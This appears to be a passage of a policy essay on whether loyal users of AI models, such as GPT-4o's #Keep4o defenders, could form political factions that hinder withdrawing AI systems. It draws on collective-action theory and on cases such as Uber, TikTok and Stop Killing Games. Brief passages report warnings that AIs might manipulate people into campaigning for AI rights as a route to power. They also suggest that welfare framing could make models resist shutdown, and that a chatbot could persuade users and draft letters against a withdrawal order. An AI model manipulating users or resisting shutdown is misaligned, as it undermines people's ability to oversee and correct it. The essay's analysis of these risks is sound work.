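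Tests of Grok also make it unlikely that Republicans were drawn to it only by steadily conservative answers. Its owner's politics are much easier to see than its average position on a quiz. *AI's Political Architecture*, a summary of research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans who rated the major models available by late summer 2025 judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Grok had moved to the right on one since earlier tests, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved more, on average, of the answers from every model tested except Grok, whose lean switched from issue to issue. These studies used different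 methods, so they do not show precisely how Grok's lean changed over time.

Grok's shift also had little to do with its audience. In July 2025 Musk publicly apologised for one of its answers and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version gave a different answer. An owner who can change a model that quickly can make it partisan without a spiral of user feedback.

Some chatbots are also deliberately partisan, but their branding may be a poor guide to the model's politics. Brookings found that Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, though it often answered the same question differently when asked again. Truth Search, which runs on the search engine Perplexity and is offered on Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited mostly conservative outlets but scored as liberal on one quiz and "outsider left" on the other. Its users may be loyal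 to Truth Social, but the underlying model is not especially conservative.

GPT-4o's defenders rejected OpenAI's newer models, even though these carried the same ChatGPT brand. No party had taken up GPT-4o as a cause, and since supporters posted in dozens of languages, the American parties would have been irrelevant to many of them.

The difference affects the reaction a developer or government could expect when it withdraws a model. People who use Grok because of Musk's politics have little reason to mourn an old version when xAI replaces it, since the name and owner stay the same. They might well object if a Democratic administration restricted Grok. GPT-4o's defenders fought OpenAI over a routine replacement, but they were few and had no political party to turn to.

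## How a user constituency could become a political faction

GPT-4o's defenders were few, but small groups often get their way against much larger ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and his explanation offers reasons to think that users attached to a model could do the same, as well as reasons to doubt it.

### Why small groups win

Olson was interested in benefits that reach everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to win them. A tariff on imported sugar raises prices for every domestic producer, whether or not that producer lobbied for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In Olson's account, a member has reason to act alone only if:

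own share of the gain × total gain > cost of acting

Suppose a sugar tariff earns ten producers a total of $10 million a year and costs a million consumers a total of $20 million, and a lobbying campaign costs $500,000. Each producer gains $1 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. Each consumer loses $20 and won't hire a lobbyist to save it. The producers win even though consumers lose twice as much as producers gain.

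A proposal to withdraw a risky AI system could divide people in the same way. Someone who talks to the model every night would lose a great deal, while most other people would be at less risk but might never notice. Olson's theory predicts that the attached users would be the ones writing to their representatives.

There are far more than ten of them, though, which weakens the prediction. If OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back, subscribers who had never signed a petition would have regained it along with those who organised one. GPT-4o had several hundred thousand daily users, but only thirty people attended a vigil, which is roughly what Olson would expect. He thought that large groups get people to take part mainly through compulsion or *selective incentives*, rewards that only participants receive, such as the insurance a trade union offers its members. The main reward in #Keep4o was probably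 the company of people who had lost the same thing, which fits Hirschman's view that people can value taking part for its own sake.

A model's maker is more like the sugar producer. It may have enough at stake to pay for organising the users itself.

### Customers as a company's allies

Politicians often leave the largest technology companies alone, even without being lobbied. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, attribute this to *platform power*, the political protection a company gets from customers who rely on it every day. A politician who restricts such a company can expect opposition from voters. They argue that platform power requires customers to both love the company and depend on it. Lego doesn't meet the second condition because people can do without it, and U.S. Steel didn't meet the first because earlier generations depended on it without loving it.

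Many of GPT-4o's defenders felt both. But the alliance between customers and a company breaks when their interests conflict, as they do when the company retires a model people want to keep. #Keep4o's members were asking regulators to investigate OpenAI, so the company could hardly use their loyalty in a dispute with a regulator.

The alliance can also break when people start thinking as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, unions and taxi firms shifted the argument over Uber to whether its drivers paid the taxes that fund the welfare state. The largest union's comic videos about "Poul Uberman" had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the fight. Culpepper and Thelen also cite an experiment in Japan in which prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. Their cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because they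 picked the cases themselves and platform power was too new to study systematically.

Two of those cases are relevant to who should decide when to withdraw an AI system. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India and urged users to support it in a public consultation. The telecoms regulator complained of a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company. Airbnb struggled in New York because its customers were visitors who could not vote there. A model's admirers would probably find it harder to influence a court or an independent regulator than a legislature. Admirers scattered across dozens of countries, as GPT-4o's were, would have little influence over any one legislature.

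### Three campaigns and how they ended

In July 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a plan to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and helped them email city hall. Within a week the city had dropped the limit and kept only the study. Culpepper and Thelen point out that features like this get customers to act together while leaving the company in control of what customers tell politicians.

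The victory lasted three years. By August 2018, several taxi drivers had killed themselves and the debate had moved to drivers' debts and pay. The city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars that month, even though riders had as much reason to want cheap rides as before.

Other companies have used the same method with mixed results. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google used its own services to try to turn Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Australia passed the law in 2021. Uber won its 2020 referendum in California, but it and its allies spent about $200 million, so the result is poor evidence of what user loyalty achieves without advertising.

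**TikTok in the United States.** In March 2024 Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The app showed users a notice urging them to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and six days later the full House passed it 352 to 65. Some members took the calls as proof that TikTok had the influence they were worried about.

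The law took effect in January 2025, and TikTok was unavailable to American users for about half a day. It came back after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. He had tried to ban the app in his first term but now credited it with helping him win young voters. He kept postponing the ban until January 2026, when a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the US business. The phone calls had failed to stop the law. Users kept TikTok because a powerful politician changed his mind, and the size of the audience probably helped to change it.

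**Stop Killing Games** had no company behind it. The campaign began after the publisher Ubisoft shut down its online racing game *The Crew* in 2024, leaving buyers unable to play it. Campaigners wanted publishers to leave games playable after ending support, which is close to what GPT-4o's defenders want for that model. They used the European Citizens' Initiative, a procedure that requires the European Commission to answer any proposal with a million verified signatures. The Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) puts the final count at 1,294,188, about 54 times the number on the largest petition for GPT-4o.

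On 16 June 2026 the European Commission declined to propose a law. Its *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) explains that copyright gives publishers exclusive rights over their games and that consumers can already claim refunds in some cases. The Commission instead offered talks on a voluntary code of conduct. EGDF, a trade body for European game developers, welcomed the offer. Britain's government had also said it had no plans to change the law, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026).

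A Californian bill would have gone further by requiring publishers to keep a game usable for three years after its last sale and, in most cases, to offer a way to play it after that. Holt (2026) reported in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* that the bill failed in the state senate. Rodriguez-Amat writes that the committee passed it, but Holt's account fits better with the campaign's response, which was to consider backing a federal bill.

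Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reports that the campaigners now hope to amend a planned EU consumer law. A draft leaked in November, and Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two industry bodies attacked its limits on loot boxes and other sales methods. This is the kind of contest Olson described, with more than a million players on one side and a few well-organised trade associations on the other.

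The Commission's copyright argument would be even harder to overcome for AI models, since developers keep the weights as trade secrets. Stop Killing Games is also a counterexample to the fear of factions, because players of rival games signed the same demand on a principle that protected all of them.

### Would belief in AI sentience divide people?

Some people already believe that chatbots can suffer, a belief that played no part in the campaigns for Uber and TikTok. It gives them a moral cause, which might hold a group together after complaints about access have faded.

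The psychologist Lucius Caviola expects a long and bitter argument over AI rights. In *AI rights will divide us*, he predicts that people who form close bonds with AI companions will want to protect them, while companies and customers will resist anything that makes AI more expensive. He expects others to oppose AI rights for safety reasons, fearing that a system with a right to autonomy could not be controlled. A 2023 survey he cites found that 38% of Americans supported some legal rights for AI and more than half opposed them. His 2026 chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, adds that a system's human-like behaviour may reveal little about its inner workings, so better evidence may not settle the matter.

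The philosopher Jonathan Birch, as quoted by Futurism, expects "subcultures that view each other as making huge mistakes". One would accuse the other of cruelty, and the other would call its critics deluded. A modest compromise might satisfy neither side. *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) considers giving AI systems roughly the protection people give vertebrate animals, but argues that this is unlikely to produce a consensus, partly because some systems will say things that sound like signs of a sophisticated mind.

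The GPT-4o campaign offers these forecasts limited support, since its members asked for little on the model's own behalf. The division that Caviola and Birch describe would also be between people who think AI can matter morally and people who don't. Someone who believes in AI rights has reason to protect Grok as well as Claude. A movement for AI rights could make it harder to withdraw any AI system, but it wouldn't necessarily set one model's users against another's.

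Sympathy may not be so evenly spread in practice. Caviola expects people to care about the AI companions they talk to and overlook systems working in the background, much as they care for pets and overlook animals in factory farms. He also warns that some AIs might manipulate people into campaigning for AI rights as part of a plan to take power.

In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned of "seemingly conscious AI", systems that show the outward signs of consciousness without having it. His main worry was that people would believe in the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. To prevent this, he urged companies to build assistants that don't present themselves as persons.

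He has since criticised the companies' own welfare policies. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. Anthropic had recently banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status.

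Researchers could test the claim about control by training two copies of a model, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how each responds to a shutdown order. Without such a test, Suleyman's mechanism is plausible but unproven. A model that expects fair treatment might resist less, for the same reason that people more readily accept decisions from institutions they trust.

Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, which studies model welfare, replied to Suleyman's 2025 essay that people can worry about users' delusions and models' welfare at the same time. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, had argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future. On that view, companies need to investigate the question, and designing models to deny consciousness would hide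 evidence without removing the problem.

### A faction can be right

If a model has moral status, defending it is not a mistake, even if its defenders are inconvenient. People who opposed slavery or cruelty to animals also formed organised groups, fought other citizens and suffered for it. The word "faction" describes how a group behaves and leaves open whether its cause is just.

Users can also have good reasons to oppose a retirement that have nothing to do with sentience. The model may be the only one that works for someone with a particular disability, a researcher may need it to repeat a study, or the company may have promised to keep it available. Officials who dismiss every complaint about a retirement as unhealthy attachment will miss the ones that deserve an answer.

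Moral status would not settle every dispute in the model's favour, since societies detain dangerous people without denying that they have rights. People who disagree about consciousness could still agree to retire a model but keep its weights, because that is reversible. The decision would be harder for a model that was too dangerous even to store because a stolen copy could do great harm.

### What a threat to leave is worth

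A company deciding whether to keep an old model can compare what it would lose with what it would save. Suppose that 100,000 subscribers prefer the model and each pays $20 a month:

100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million a year

The company loses all of that only if every one of them leaves for a year. It also saves money on each person who goes, because it no longer has to answer their messages. The rest of the example uses three invented figures, since companies don't publish the real ones:

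- Serving one subscriber costs $5 a month, so each departure costs the company $15 a month, or $180 a year.
- Keeping the old model available costs an extra $6 million a year in chips and staff.
- Those who leave stay away for a full year.

| Share who leave | Revenue lost | Loss after savings | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | Retire the model |
| 25% | $6 million | $4.5 million | Retire the model |
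| 50% | $12 million | $9 million | Keep the model |
| 100% | $24 million | $18 million | Keep the model |

The break-even point is a third of the subscribers:

$6 million ÷ (100,000 × $180) = 33%

How long people stay away matters as much as how many leave. If half of them cancel but come back after three months, the company loses only $2.25 million and should retire the model. Screenshots of cancellations, even many of them, are therefore weak evidence of bargaining power unless the same people are still gone several months later.

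On these figures, a "legacy tier" like the one campaigners proposed in May 2026 looks cheap. An extra $5 a month from each of the 100,000 subscribers would cover the $6 million, as would $10 a month from half of them. OpenAI may still have had good reason to refuse. If keeping the model added more than $12 million a year in expected legal costs, retiring it would be cheaper even if all 100,000 subscribers left for the year. Costs that high are plausible given the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

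### How 3% of voters could decide

Attached users might matter more in a close vote than in a company's finances. Suppose the public votes on whether to withdraw an AI system, with 52% for withdrawal and 48% against. If 3% of all voters, all of them from the majority, commit themselves to the system and switch sides, withdrawal loses by 49 to 51. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so a 3% group can overturn a four-point lead.

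The result depends on the whole group starting in the majority, but people attached to a system would more likely oppose its withdrawal from the start.

| What the committed 3% do | For withdrawal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start in favour, then switch | 49% | 51% | System stays |
| All start in favour, then don't vote | 50.5% | 49.5% | System withdrawn |
| Start divided 52–48 like everyone else, then unite against | 50.4% | 49.6% | System withdrawn |

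In the last row, only about half of the group has a vote to switch, so the group would need to make up nearly 4% of the electorate to produce a tie. The example also assumes that no one else reacts to the group's campaign. If the campaign annoyed slightly more than 1% of voters into switching to the side that supports withdrawal, withdrawal would win.

About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so the group would need more than 4.6 million people to make up three per cent of voters. That is over five times the highest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users worldwide. No single retired model has come close to that number, although a popular model still in service could.

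However, voters rarely get to decide on one AI system. They usually choose between candidates who disagree about many things. A candidate may lose few votes by ignoring a majority that mildly favours withdrawing a system, if most of those people would not change their vote over it. A much smaller group can have more influence on the candidate if its members would.

### The leverage argument

The larger worry is that several AI systems could each have such supporters. People can bargain with AI companies and governments partly because they can threaten to stop using a system or to have it shut down. That threat is credible only if enough people would carry it out, and committed supporters won't do so against the system they support. If every major system has a loyal following, people can't credibly threaten all of them together, and they lose a means of control that they would need most if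 all the systems posed the same danger.

Suppose there are three systems, and each has the unconditional support of a different 20% of the public. A proposal to withdraw one system would start with 20% of the public opposed, while a proposal to pause all three would start with 60% opposed, even if every one of those people would gladly pause the other two. A developer could also tell its supporters that any restriction was a rival's attack on them, which would sometimes be true.

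With the same numbers, however, rival camps could make it easier to withdraw a single system, because 40% of the public would be committed to its competitors and might enjoy seeing it go. Factions would mainly weaken people's power to impose common rules, but they might increase the power to punish one company, even one that had done nothing wrong.

For loyalty to have this effect, five conditions probably need to hold together:

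- **Lasting loyalty**: people stay committed for years, or at least long enough to affect an election or a company's annual results.
- **A cause beyond access**: they have something to fight for besides getting the product back.
- **Organisation**: someone can turn scattered users into votes, money or cancellations.
- **A patron**: a company, party or politician gains from their support and pays for the campaign.
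- **Rival camps**: other people are loyal to competing systems and oppose them.

| Case | Lasting loyalty | Cause beyond access | Organisation | Patron | Rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Unclear | No | Weak | No | No |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 3, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Weak | Anthropic | No |
| Claude and the Pentagon, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Weak | Anthropic | Partly |
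| Grok, 2025–26 | Unclear | Yes | None visible | Elon Musk | Partly |
| Uber in New York, 2015 | Weak | Partly | By the company | Uber | No |
| TikTok, 2024–26 | Yes | Partly | By the company | ByteDance, then Trump | No |
| Stop Killing Games, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These scores are judgements, and some are generous. Claude gets "partly" for rival camps because many people deleted ChatGPT in the same week, and Grok gets it because Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did in an experiment. Neither fact shows two groups of users organising against each other.

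No case meets all five conditions. GPT-4o's defenders were loyal and organised, but they were fighting the company that could have been their patron. Claude and Grok had patrons, but nobody has tested whether most of their supporters would give anything up for the models. Claude Opus 3 had devoted users and a sympathetic maker, so there was nothing to fight about.

The case to watch for is therefore one where a government orders the withdrawal of a model that people have relied on for years, and its maker fights the order. The maker would have the same motive as Uber did in New York, but it would have a better tool. Uber could put a button in its app, while a chatbot could raise the subject, answer the user's doubts and draft the letter.

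Rival groups of users might form along party lines. Brookings describes a Trump administration order that tells federal agencies to buy only models showing "ideological neutrality", which the order defines partly by listing ideas that conservatives dislike. Brookings also asked chatbots to rate the two American parties out of 100. Most refused or gave both parties 50, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Arya is a small product, so it is evidence that someone will supply a partisan chatbot, but not evidence of wide demand for one.

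### Reasons to doubt it

AI models may not last long enough to acquire a political faction. OpenAI now retires some within months of release, and a political movement takes longer than that to build. Culpepper and Thelen also doubt that consumers' anger lasts, since public outrage at technology companies has tended to fade. Stop Killing Games is an exception. PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games says the fight goes on* describes its rise from a niche cause to a hearing at the European Parliament within two years, and the campaign continued after the Commission's refusal.

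Fast turnover could also shift people's loyalty from individual models to the longer-lasting brand or the company behind it. The names Claude and Grok have already outlived many models. Someone who stops caring which version answers may still care a great deal about who makes it, and loyalty to a company is easier to use in politics because it lasts through every update. Companies that replace their models quickly may face fewer campaigns like #Keep4o and have more customers of the kind Culpepper and Thelen describe.

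Many people also use more than one chatbot. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about half of American adults used chatbots, but the shares using ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude add up to 82%, so the average user must have used at least 1.6 of them. Someone who already uses a second chatbot has less to fear from losing the first and less reason to see the second one's users as opponents. But a person can use Gemini for spreadsheets and still be devoted to a companion on ChatGPT.

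The most important objection is that GPT-4o's defenders mostly made demands of OpenAI. Lai's protesters wanted a say over products they paid for, which does not require them to oppose other users. Cancelling subscriptions together is also a way to bargain with an AI company, and a public that had practised it might be better at forcing companies to accept safety rules, if it wanted them.

The campaigners' interests conflict with those of some other people. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, for example, would have reason to oppose publishing the model's weights. So far the campaigners have argued about this with OpenAI and have not organised against the families. If they began company-funded lobbying to limit such lawsuits, they would be much closer to a faction than at any time since August 2025.
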